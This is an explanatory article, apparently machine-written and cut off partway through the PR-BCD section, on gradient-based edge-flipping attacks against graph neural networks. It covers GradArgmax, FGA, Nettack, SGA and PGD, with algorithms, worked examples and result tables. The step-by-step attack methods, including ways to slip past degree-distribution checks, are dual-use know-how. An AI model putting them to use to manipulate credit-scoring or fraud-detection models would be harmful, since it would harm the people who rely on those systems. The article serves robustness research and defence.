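# Gradient-based edge attacks on graph neural networks and the large gradients of the edges they flip

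## Graph neural networks and what an edge attacker may change

A gradient-based edge attack makes a graph neural network give wrong answers by adding or removing a few of the connections in its input. It uses a derivative to choose which connections to change. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. A graph neural network (GNN) is a learned model that takes a graph as input and computes a result for each node that depends on the nodes around it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default choice for data with relational structure, with uses including drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

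In some of these uses, outsiders can edit the graph. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, give the example of credit scoring. A model may learn that a person with many high-credit contacts probably has good credit too. A criminal can then look creditworthy by connecting to the right people on Facebook or LinkedIn, which takes almost no money or effort. The edges changed in such attacks tend to have large derivatives, so a defender might hope to find them by looking for large derivatives. Whether this works depends on what the derivative measures and whose model is used to compute it.

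### From a graph to a prediction

In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. Each node has a feature vector, which here records the words that occur in the paper. These vectors form the rows of the feature matrix X. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry a_uv is 1 if nodes u and v share an edge and 0 otherwise. For a graph with N nodes, A is an N × N matrix, and it is symmetric when edges have no direction. Most experiments on edge attacks use three citation graphs: Cora (2,708 papers and 5,429 links), Citeseer (3,327 and 4,732) and PubMed (19,717 and 44,338).

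The standard victim in those experiments is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

H′ = σ(Â H W), with Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

H holds the current vector of every node, one per row, and in the first layer it equals X. W is a matrix of trainable weights that all nodes share. The function σ acts on each number separately; the usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. I is the identity matrix, and adding it to A gives each node an edge to itself, so the sum includes the node's own vector as well as its neighbours'. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_u is the number of neighbours of u plus one. The two factors D^(−1/2) divide the entry of A + I for u and v by √(d_u d_v), which keeps nodes with many neighbours from producing very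 large sums. H′ holds the new node vectors.

Each layer computes a node's new vector by taking a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, then applying a learned transformation. Kipf and Welling stack two layers and finish with a softmax, which turns each node's scores into probabilities. Information travels one edge per layer, so in a two-layer GCN a nearby edge can change a node's predicted class even if it doesn't touch that node.

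An edge flip at node u changes one entry of A from 0 to 1 or back. This adds or removes one term in u's sum and changes the weights of all the others. Suppose u has three neighbours, each of which also has three. Every weight in u's sum is then 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. If an edge is then added from u to a node that had a single neighbour before, the new neighbour gets the largest weight, 1/√(5 × 3) ≈ 0.26, while the weight of each old neighbour drops to about 0.22 and u's weight on itself drops to 0.20.

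In the citation example, the model predicts a class for each node in one large graph. The other common task is to predict a single class for a whole graph, for instance whether a molecule has some medical effect, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The layers work as before, but a readout then pools all the node vectors into one vector, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and a final classifier predicts the graph's class from that vector. The readout doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. A node classifier usually trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it will later label, with only their labels hidden (transductive learning), whereas a graph classifier is applied to new graphs after training.

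### The attacker's problem

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, state the attack as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation it reads

maximise L(f_θ(A′, X)) over A′, subject to at most Δ edge flips between A and A′.

Here f_θ is the victim model, the classifier under attack, with weights θ. L is a loss that grows as the predictions get worse, and Δ is the budget. In an undirected graph, one flip changes two entries of the matrix, a_uv and a_vu, but counts as one change against the budget. Many experiments set the budget as a share of the existing edges, which *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls a "perturbation rate"; 5% of Cora's edges is 271 flips. For attacks on a single node, the budget more often depends on that node's number of neighbours.

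The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Another loss uses the classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the node.

The problem above holds θ fixed, so it describes an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the graph that a trained model receives at prediction time. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. The weights then also depend on A′, because training minimises the loss on the altered graph, and the attacker's optimisation problem contains the training problem. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, consider evasion unrealistic for node classifiers, since the operator of a transductive model normally retrains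 it on the current graph. This objection is much weaker for classifiers of whole graphs, which continue to receive new inputs after training.

A targeted attack aims at one node or a chosen few. It is direct if the attacker edits the target's own edges, and an influencer attack if the attacker can edit only around other nodes. An untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the graph with one shared budget, which is harder in that a single altered graph has to spoil many predictions at once. For classifiers of whole graphs, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, instead use "targeted" for an attack that forces one particular wrong label. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, avoids the clash by using "local" and "global" for the node-level distinction. Below, "targeted" has the node-level meaning unless otherwise stated.

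### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the graph, the labels, the model and its weights. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the victim model's weights. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. These definitions come from Jin and colleagues, and other researchers define the terms differently. Dai and colleagues, for instance, subdivide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's confidence or only its final label.

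The choice of setting depends on the purpose of the study. Günnemann favours the white-box setting for measuring robustness, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compares seven attacks in the gray-box setting, as a compromise between realism and diagnostic value.

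A gray-box attacker doesn't have the victim's weights, so it can't compute the victim's gradients. Instead, it trains a surrogate model on the same graph and labels, finds flips that damage the surrogate, and applies them to the real graph, relying on the damage carrying over. Zügner and colleagues use a two-layer GCN without the ReLU as the surrogate, which reduces to softmax(Â²XW) with a single weight matrix W. This model is crude, but it still averages over neighbours as a GCN does. Günnemann reports that attacks seem to transfer across many models, including some with quite different designs, but notes that nobody fully understands why.

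The edges that a gray-box attacker flips have large gradients in the attacker's surrogate model, which the defender does not have. A defender can search for large gradients in their own model, but these gradients match the surrogate's only to the extent that the two models are similar.

### Keeping the change inconspicuous

A budget alone does not guarantee that the altered graph looks normal, so many attacks have further constraints. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, forbid flips that leave a node with no edges. Dai and colleagues can confine changes to pairs of nodes within a few steps of each other, reasoning that a sudden friendship between people with no friends in common looks suspicious.

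The best-known rule limits how much an attacker may change the degree distribution, which is how many nodes have one neighbour, two neighbours and so on. In many real networks, this distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with x neighbours is proportional to x^(−α). Zügner and colleagues estimate α for the original graph, the altered graph and the two sets of degrees pooled together. They then compute a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better two separate power laws fit than one common law, and allow a flip only if the statistic stays below about 0.004. Attacks in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still follow this rule.

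A graph with a few flipped edges can pass this test, even though the test would reject 95% of pairs of degree sets drawn independently from the same power law. The attacked graph is an edited copy of the original, so the statistic starts at zero, and each flip changes only two degrees by one. The test also ignores which nodes the added edges connect, so a graph can pass with a handful of new edges between papers on unrelated topics, which may be very easy to spot by other means.

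### Why nobody tries every combination

A graph of N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes that an attacker could flip, or 3,665,278 for Cora. If testing one altered graph took a millisecond, trying each flip on its own would take about an hour, and trying every set of two flips would take about 213 years. For a budget of 271 flips, the 5% mentioned above, the number of possible sets has more than 1,200 digits. In a poisoning attack, testing each candidate would also require training a model from scratch.

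Zügner and Günnemann put the number of ways to choose Δ edge flips in a graph of N nodes at order N^(2Δ), which grows exponentially with the budget Δ. Better exact methods are unlikely to make the search practical in general, because Geisler and colleagues note that the problem is often NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. Attackers therefore need a fast way to rank the node pairs, and the gradient provides one.

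### The gradient of an edge that does not exist

The entries of A are zeros and ones, but a derivative describes very small changes. Zügner and colleagues argued in 2018 that gradient methods were poorly suited to graphs for this reason. However, the GCN formula does not require a_uv to be 0 or 1. If the entry is 0.3, the layer still returns an output, as if the two nodes shared a weak edge. Allowing such values is called a relaxation, and it gives the loss an ordinary derivative with respect to every entry. The derivative for the pair u and v is the edge gradient, g_uv.

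It may seem odd that an absent edge should have a gradient at all. Dai and colleagues make the reason plain by rewriting the sum over a node's neighbours as a sum over all nodes, with a coefficient in front of each term: 1 for neighbours, 0 for everyone else. Leave out the degree normalisation for a moment and node u receives

Σ_v a_uv m_v,

where m_v is the message that v would send. The derivative of this sum with respect to a_uv is m_v, whether a_uv is currently 0 or 1. A zero coefficient silences the message but leaves its derivative alone. Restoring the normalisation adds terms for the changes in degree. The chain rule then carries everything through the remaining layers to the loss, and one backward pass yields the gradients of all pairs together.

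That convenience requires a lot of memory. PubMed has about 194 million pairs of nodes, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking its full matrix takes around 20 gigabytes.

For undirected graphs, g_uv here is the sum of the derivatives with respect to a_uv and a_vu, because the two entries change together. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the average of the two derivatives instead, which halves every value but doesn't change the ranking.

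### The flip score and its sign

A positive gradient says that increasing a_uv raises the loss. The attacker can use that only if the edge is absent, because an existing edge cannot go above 1. A negative gradient is useful only if the edge is present. The flip score combines the two cases:

flip score = g_uv × (1 − 2a_uv).

The bracket equals +1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, which is the change that a flip makes to a_uv. The score multiplies this change by the gradient, giving a first-order estimate of how much the flip would raise the loss. Here are the four possible cases, with made-up gradients.

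| Pair at present | g_uv | 1 − 2a_uv | Flip score | Estimated effect of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | +0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | Adding the edge raises the loss |
| No edge | −0.9 | +1 | −0.9 | Adding the edge lowers the loss |
| Edge | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | Removing the edge raises the loss |
| Edge | +0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | Removing the edge lowers the loss |

The attacker does not flip the pair with the largest absolute gradient, −0.9, because that gradient has the wrong sign. Chen and colleagues select pairs by absolute gradient, so they have to skip such pairs explicitly. A large gradient therefore does not prove that flipping an edge would help the attacker, and an untouched graph will contain many large gradients with the wrong sign.

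Sign conventions differ between papers. Here, L is the loss the attacker wants to raise, a positive g_uv favours adding the edge, and a higher flip score means a more promising flip. Chen and colleagues use the same convention. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack loss that the attacker minimises, so its gradients have the opposite sign. It also gives each pair a separate variable that indicates whether to flip it, multiplied by +1 for edges the attacker can add and −1 for edges the attacker can remove. That factor equals 1 − 2a_uv, and the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the variable, before any flips, is the flip score with its sign reversed.

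Zügner and Günnemann's attack is the hardest to interpret. They also write the attack as a minimisation, in their case of the negative of the ordinary training loss, but their algorithm picks the pair with the highest score, which is inconsistent if read literally. The procedure makes sense if the score uses the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to raise, so we adopt that reading here.

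The sign of the flip score also depends on whether it is computed before or after the attack. Suppose an attacker adds an edge because its gradient is +0.8, and the gradient barely changes afterwards. In the altered graph a_uv is now 1, so the pair's flip score is −0.8, which means that removing the edge would lower the loss. A defender sees only the altered graph and should therefore expect a successful flip to have a negative score.

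## Greedy attacks that flip the edge with the largest gradient

The simplest attack based on flip scores flips the pair with the highest score, recomputes all the scores on the altered graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. This attack is greedy because each step takes the flip that looks best at that moment, without planning ahead. For a single target node, the loop runs as follows.

1. Train a surrogate model on the original graph, or take the victim's own weights if the attacker knows them. Keep the weights fixed from here on.
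2. Compute the loss at the target, then run one backward pass to get the gradient g_uv of every candidate pair.
3. Turn each gradient into a flip score. Discard pairs with negative scores, pairs that the attacker's rules forbid and pairs that the attack has already flipped.
4. Flip the pair with the highest remaining score.
5. Go back to step 2 with the altered graph. Stop after Δ flips, or earlier if no candidates remain.

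The weights stay fixed even if the attacker expects the victim to retrain on the altered graph. Meta-gradient attacks, covered in a later section, do not make this simplification.

### Why the loop computes the gradient again

An attacker could instead compute the gradient once and flip the Δ pairs with the highest scores. This needs one backward pass rather than Δ. However, the gradient is computed on the original graph, and every flip changes node degrees and therefore the gradients of other pairs.

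A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose each node contributes one number, and a model averages these numbers over the target and its neighbours. The average serves as the classification margin, so the model classifies the target correctly as long as the average is positive. The target contributes 2 and its only neighbour contributes 8, so the average is 5. Two other nodes are not connected to the target and would contribute −3 each if they were. The attacker may flip two edges and wants to lower the average.

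On the original graph, adding either new edge has a flip score of 4, and removing the old edge has a score of 1.5. An attacker who computes the gradient once adds both new edges. The average falls to (2 + 8 − 3 − 3)/4 = 1, and the model still classifies the target correctly. The greedy loop adds one new edge and then recomputes the gradient. The score for adding the second edge drops to 1.78, while the score for removing the old edge rises to 1.89, so the attacker removes the old edge. The average becomes (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, and the model misclassifies the target.

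Recomputing the gradients does not guarantee the best set of flips, because the greedy loop never undoes a bad flip. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The Confidence Trap* when they used a greedy loop to distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. Flipping the edge that lowered confidence most could also change the label, which ended the attack too early. They added a beam search, which carries several partly altered graphs from step to step instead of one.

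### GradArgmax

GradArgmax, the version by Dai and colleagues, is a white-box attack that differentiates the victim model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the coefficient of every node pair. The computation it requires therefore grows at least with the square of the number of nodes.

Their formulas do not specify whether the attacker recomputes the gradient after each flip. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, interpret GradArgmax as computing the gradient once and then selecting the Δ largest entries. The two versions are equivalent in the original experiment on nodes, which allowed only one flip.

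In that experiment, the victim was a trained GCN, and the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target. With so few options, Dai and colleagues could also try every allowed deletion, which finds the best possible attack. They ran the test on 1,000 nodes from each of three citation graphs and on 812 nodes from Finance, a graph with about 2.4 million nodes built from one day's e-commerce transactions. The table gives the GCN's accuracy.

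| Graph | No attack | Random deletion | GradArgmax | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 86.3% | 85.2% |

GradArgmax achieved more than 90% of the possible drop in accuracy on the citation graphs and about two thirds of it on Finance. This is a good result for a method that never tests a flip, but the task was fairly easy. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average, so there are usually few nearby edges to choose from. The experiment also did not test adding edges, although nearly all pairs of nodes in a sparse graph have no edge between them. GradArgmax did much worse against classifiers of whole graphs, which a later section covers.

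### The Fast Gradient Attack

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) follows the loop above almost exactly. Chen and colleagues train a two-layer GCN and differentiate the cross-entropy at the target node with respect to the full adjacency matrix. They then flip the eligible node pair with the largest absolute gradient and recompute the gradient. The direct version may flip only the target's own edges, the indirect version only edges elsewhere, and the unlimited version any edge.

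They attacked 20 random nodes from each class, with up to 20 flips per target, and retrained the GCN on each altered graph before checking its prediction. The table shows the share of targets that the retrained GCN misclassified and, in brackets, the average number of flips needed, counting each failure as 20. Pol.Blogs is a network of 1,490 political blogs with two classes.

| Graph | FGA, unlimited | FGA, direct | FGA, indirect | Random flips |
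|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100% (2.5) | 100% (3.2) | 88% (6.8) | 6% (17.0) |
| Citeseer | 100% (3.5) | 100% (3.9) | 91% (7.7) | 2% (19.4) |
| Pol.Blogs | 88% (8.4) | 86% (8.8) | 26% (17.6) | 0% (20.0) |

Letting the attack flip edges anywhere saved less than one flip per target compared with the direct attack. Most of the damage can therefore be done at the target's own edges, where a flip changes the target's neighbourhood sum directly rather than through another node. The indirect attack mostly failed on Pol.Blogs, where nodes have about 26 neighbours on average, so changing any one neighbour has little effect.

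A budget of 20 flips is generous, about five times the average number of neighbours in Cora, so the average flip counts are more informative than the 100% success rates. Well-connected nodes were harder to attack. Direct FGA succeeded on 87% of the 40 nodes with the most links in Cora and needed 6.6 flips on average.

The altered graphs also misled methods that differ a lot from a GCN, such as DeepWalk, which learns node vectors from random walks through the graph and ignores node features. Direct FGA on Cora succeeded against DeepWalk for 97% of targets, but needed about twice as many flips as against the GCN.

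### Nettack measures each flip instead of estimating it

Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, is also greedy but does not rank edges by gradient. For each candidate, it computes the surrogate's output on the graph with that flip already made. The surrogate is the GCN without ReLU from the previous section. If t is the target, y its true class and Â′ the normalised adjacency matrix after the flip, the candidate's score is

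max over c ≠ y of [Â′²XW]_tc, minus [Â′²XW]_ty.

This is the negative of the surrogate's classification margin, so the attacker picks the flip that leaves the smallest margin. Nettack then makes that flip and scores the candidates again.

Computing Â′² from scratch for thousands of candidates would be slow, but most of it isn't needed. XW stays the same throughout the attack, and the target's scores depend only on row t of Â′². For another node v, the entry of Â² in that row is

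[Â²]_tv = (1/√(d_t d_v)) × (a_tv/d_t + a_tv/d_v + Σ_k a_tk a_kv/d_k).

The sum runs over nodes k that link t to v in two steps. Flipping the edge between m and n changes only the degrees of the two nodes and the two-step paths through them. Nettack can therefore update each entry by correcting a few terms, however large the graph is. Most entries in the row are zero, since few nodes lie within two steps of the target.

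In the averaging example, removing the old edge lowers the average from 5 to 2, while adding a new edge lowers it only to 2.33. An attacker who measures the effect of each flip would therefore start with the removal, but a gradient-based attacker would start with an addition, because its flip score is 4 and the removal's is only 1.5. *EvA* (2025) points out that an edge gradient can even have the wrong sign for a full flip from 0 to 1.

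Later papers disagree about whether Nettack is gradient-based. Ngo and colleagues describe it that way, whereas Li and colleagues list it among the attacks that do not use gradients. The confusion arises because Nettack can also alter node features, and it uses a gradient for those. With the competing class fixed, the surrogate's margin is linear in the features X, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a feature. For edges, Nettack computes exact changes in the surrogate's margin without using gradients, so a defender can't assume that the edges it flips have large gradients.

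The scores are exact only for the surrogate with its weights fixed, so Zügner and colleagues tested whether the attack also worked against an ordinary GCN retrained on the altered graphs. They chose 40 targets in each of five random splits of the data and allowed each target two more changes than it had neighbours. As a baseline, they adapted the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, to flip edges. The table shows the share of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

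| Graph | No attack | Nettack | Gradient baseline | Random edges to other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% |
| Citeseer | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| Pol.Blogs | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% |

The gradient baseline was nearly as effective as Nettack on the two citation graphs, but slightly worse than choosing edges at random on the blog graph. Zügner and colleagues attribute this to gradients being poorly suited to discrete data.

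Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking a few months later. In their tests on Cora, direct FGA needed 3.2 flips on average and Nettack needed 6.1. FGA also did better on the blog network. Both results can be true, because the gradient methods, targets and budgets differed. Nettack also has to preserve the degree distribution, which FGA does not. Each group found that its own attack was best, so neither comparison settles whether exact scores beat gradients.

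### Why storing only existing edges rules out additions

FGA needs the full adjacency matrix, which takes too much memory for large graphs. The matrix for OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, has about 28.7 billion entries. At four bytes each, a single copy takes 107 GiB. Ngo and colleagues could not run FGA on this graph using graphics cards with 44 GB of memory.

Nearly all of these entries are zeros, so graph software usually stores a sparse matrix, which lists only the existing edges and their values. OGB-arXiv has 1.2 million edges, so the list easily fits in memory. The model gives the same predictions with a sparse matrix as with a dense one, because a zero entry adds nothing to a neighbourhood sum.

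Automatic differentiation software returns a derivative for each number that enters the computation. The full matrix holds a 0 for each absent edge, but the sparse list has no entry for absent edges, so the backward pass returns no gradients for them. With the sparse list, the attacker therefore gets gradients only for existing edges, which can be flipped only by removing them.

Li and colleagues say this is why GradArgmax only deletes edges when it uses sparse storage. The restriction makes the attack much weaker. It also means that if the budget equals the target's number of neighbours, a direct attack will cut every edge the target has. Li and colleagues considered that an unfair comparison, so they gave GradArgmax the full matrix in their own tests.

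An attacker can add a few unconnected node pairs to the sparse edge list with the value 0. This leaves the predictions unchanged but gives those pairs gradients, so the attack can add them as edges. The difficulty is choosing the pairs before knowing their gradients.

### SGA: a small subgraph with a few possible additions

Li and colleagues' Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) uses its surrogate's predictions to make this choice. The surrogate has the same linear form as Nettack's. The loss is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class.

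Only nodes within two steps of the target can affect its prediction, so SGA extracts the subgraph containing those nodes and ignores the rest of the graph. Some nodes at the border of the subgraph lose edges, so SGA uses their degrees from the full graph. The subgraph then gives exactly the same prediction for the target as the full graph.

To make additions possible, SGA looks for nodes in the wrong class that the surrogate predicts is most likely for the target. If the target is a paper on neural networks and that class is theory, the candidates are the theory papers. In a graph with N nodes and C classes of similar size, this leaves about N/C candidates, or roughly 355 in the version of Cora used here. SGA computes the gradients of the edges from the target to these nodes and keeps only the Δ largest, since the attacker can't add more than Δ edges.

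SGA then repeats the usual steps of computing flip scores and flipping the best-scoring pair. When it adds an edge, the new neighbour may bring other nodes within two steps of the target, and SGA adds these to the subgraph. In an influencer attack, the possible new edges start from the target's neighbours instead of the target.

A drawback of this shortcut is that SGA never connects the target to a node from a third class, even if that edge has a larger gradient. In a direct attack, it is designed to add edges between the target and nodes of a different class.

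Li and colleagues also divide the surrogate's raw scores by 5 before the softmax, because very confident predictions made the gradients vanish. In exact arithmetic, this wouldn't change which node pair the attack selects. The softmax denominator cancels in a difference of two log-probabilities, so the division shrinks all gradients by the same factor. The division can only help where the computer rounds a tiny probability to zero.

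They tested the attacks on 1,000 random targets per graph, with a budget equal to the target's number of neighbours, and retrained the victim after each attack. The largest graph was Reddit, with 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN after direct attacks.

| Graph | No attack | GradArgmax | Nettack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 13.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
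| Cora | 83.5% | 32.6% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Reddit | 93.6% | did not run | did not run | 5.4% |

SGA matched or slightly beat Nettack, so on these graphs estimating the effect of flips from gradients worked at least as well as measuring it. GradArgmax, which also uses gradients, did far worse. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to SGA's loss function, its rescaled scores and its focus on a small subgraph. But by their description GradArgmax also computed its gradients only once, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of that difference. The averaging example suggests that the effect could be large.

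Influencer attacks, which change edges around the target's neighbours, were much weaker for every method. On Cora, the GCN still classified 56% of targets correctly after an influencer attack by SGA or Nettack.

### Time and memory in practice

On PubMed, Li and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per target for SGA, 14 seconds for GradArgmax and 40 seconds for Nettack, not counting the time to train the surrogate. SGA needed about 4 kilobytes to store its subgraph, while GradArgmax needed 1.5 gigabytes to store the full matrix. On Reddit, SGA took 12 seconds per target, because nodes there have about 100 neighbours on average, which makes their two-step neighbourhoods large.

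The advantage is smaller in the newer measurements by Ngo and colleagues, who report total times in seconds for 50 targets.

| Attack | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | PubMed, 1 flip | PubMed, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.4 | 1.6 | 14 | 59 |
| SGA | 17 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Nettack | 20 | 63 | 424 | 1,754 |

SGA's running time hardly depends on the graph or the budget, which suggests that most of it is fixed set-up time. FGA is by far the fastest on Cora, where the full matrix has only 7.3 million entries and a graphics card can process it almost instantly. On PubMed, FGA becomes slower than SGA as the number of flips grows, because each flip requires another pass over the full matrix. Nettack needs little memory, but it is slow because it has to score every candidate separately at every step. On OGB-arXiv, Nettack did not finish within the 120-hour limit, while SGA did.

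## Attacks that relax the adjacency matrix and optimise all edges together

A greedy attack makes one flip at a time and does not undo it. The projected gradient descent (PGD) topology attack of Xu and colleagues instead gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, adjusts all the numbers together over many rounds, and converts them into flips only at the end. A pair that looks promising in an early round can therefore still be left unflipped.

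### The PGD topology attack

The number for nodes u and v is a flip variable, s_uv. A value of 0 leaves the pair as it is, and a value of 1 flips it. Values in between give the edge a fractional weight:

a′_uv = a_uv + (1 − 2a_uv) s_uv.

With s_uv = 0.3, an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge's weight drops to 0.7. The attack keeps the model's weights fixed and proceeds as follows.

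1. Set every flip variable to zero or close to it.
2. Compute the loss on the fractional graph, then run one backward pass to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every flip variable.
3. Multiply each derivative by a learning rate and add the result to its variable.
4. Project the variables, which means moving them to the nearest values that respect the budget.
5. Return to step 2. Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds, with a learning rate that shrank from round to round.
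6. Use the final variables as probabilities to draw a graph with whole edges.

The attack raises the loss, so it is gradient ascent. Xu and colleagues call it "descent" because they minimise a loss with the opposite sign.

If all variables start at zero, the derivatives in step 2 of the first round are the flip scores on the original graph. In later rounds, the attack computes the gradient on a graph where many edges have fractional weights, and each variable accumulates its updates over all rounds. An edge that this attack flips must have had high scores during the attack, but not necessarily one of the highest scores on the original graph.

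### Projecting onto the budget

The flip variables must lie between 0 and 1, and their sum must not exceed the budget Δ. Step 3 usually breaks both rules, so the attack projects the variables back onto the allowed set. It first clips them, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If the sum is now within the budget, the projection is finished. Otherwise, the attack goes back to the unclipped values, subtracts the same amount μ from each and clips again, choosing μ so that the sum is exactly Δ. Xu and colleagues prove that this gives the allowed point closest to the unclipped values.

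Suppose the budget is 2 and there are five pairs, whose variables after step 3 are 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.2. Clipping alone gives a sum of 2.9, which is over the budget. Subtracting μ = 0.3 and then clipping gives 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.

The attack finds μ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the right value. This works because increasing μ never raises the sum. In the example, μ must lie between −1.2, where every variable clips to 1, and 1.4, where every variable clips to 0. The midpoint, 0.1, gives a sum of 2.6, which is too high, so μ must be larger. The midpoint of the remaining interval, 0.75, gives a sum of 0.8, which is too low, so μ must be smaller. Twelve halvings determine μ to within 0.001. The number of halvings depends on the width of the interval, not on the number of pairs.

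Once the budget is used up, the projection subtracts the same μ from every pair's weight, so a pair keeps its weight only if its derivative continues to add about as much.

### Turning fractions back into edges

The victim needs a graph whose edges are either present or absent, so Xu and colleagues draw 20 random sets of flips, in which each pair flips with probability s_uv. They discard the sets that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. In the example, the first pair always flips, and the next two flip with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In 24% of draws, all three pairs flip and the set exceeds the budget of 2.

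Geisler and colleagues also try flipping the Δ pairs with the largest variables, which always stays within the budget and often gives a stronger attack. Either way, the attack optimises the loss on a fractional graph, but the loss on the final graph may be lower. They recommend monitoring this difference.

### How much damage PGD does

Xu and colleagues attacked a trained GCN on Cora and Citeseer with a budget of 5% of the edges. The attacker did not know the labels of the test nodes, so the attacks used the predictions of a separately trained model. The table shows the share of 1,000 test nodes that the GCN misclassified, averaged over five splits of the data. DICE removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. Meta-Self is the meta-gradient attack by Zügner and Günnemann, and the greedy attack is the same method without retraining. The Carlini–Wagner loss is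 based on the classification margin and is explained below.

| Attack on the fixed GCN | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4% | 34.1% |
| Min-max, Carlini–Wagner | 26.0% | 34.7% |

PGD did more damage than the greedy attack on both graphs, by 2.8 percentage points on Cora with cross-entropy. This advantage may not be general. With the same loss and a 5% budget, Geisler and colleagues found PGD only 0.4 points ahead of the greedy attack on Cora-ML, a related citation graph. Meta-Self does badly in this table partly because it is designed for poisoning, whereas these attacks left the model's weights unchanged.

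### The min-max variant

If the victim will retrain on the altered graph, the attacker wants flips that still do damage afterwards. Xu and colleagues write this as

maximise over s the minimum over θ of L(s, θ).

The inner minimum represents the victim, who trains the weights θ to perform well on the altered graph. The min-max attack alternates between training the weights on the current fractional graph (for 20 steps in the experiments) and making one PGD update to the flip variables. Each PGD update treats the current weights as fixed, so it does not account for how a flip would change later training, which meta-gradient attacks calculate.

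The table above shows that the min-max attack was weaker than PGD against the fixed GCN. This is expected because PGD could specialise in one set of weights. Against the retrained model, min-max with cross-entropy produced error rates of 30.8% on Cora and 37.5% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% for Meta-Self. These figures are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues warn that the weights from the alternating procedure may be poorly trained, which would cause errors even without well-chosen flips. They also give no result for ordinary PGD against the retrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining during the attack helps.

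Reversing the order of the two problems gives a defence in which the model trains at each step against the strongest flips PGD can find. On Cora, this lowered the error rate under a 5% PGD attack from 28.0% to 22.0%, while the error rate on the original graph stayed at about 18%. On Citeseer, the error rate under attack fell from 36.0% to 32.2%.

### The memory that all pairs need

Like FGA, PGD works with all pairs of nodes at once, so it runs out of memory on large graphs. The table below, from figures by Geisler and colleagues, compares the full adjacency matrix with a sparse list of existing edges. Products is a graph of items sold by Amazon, and Papers100M is a citation graph.

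| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Sparse list |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB (107 GiB) | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack also has to store intermediate results, so it needs about ten times as much memory as the matrix. Geisler and colleagues estimate that PGD on OGB-arXiv would take around 1 TB.

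### Optimising a changing random block

Geisler and colleagues avoid storing a flip variable for every pair of nodes with Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD). At any moment, PR-BCD stores flip variables for only a random block of b pairs and treats all others as zero, so the memory it needs beyond the model's is proportional to b. The block must be larger than the budget but can be far smaller than the total number of pairs.

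1. Draw b random pairs and add them to the sparse edge list with tiny weights. The weights must not be exactly zero, because some sparse operations drop zero entries.
2. Make one PGD update, with gradients and projection only for the pairs in the block.
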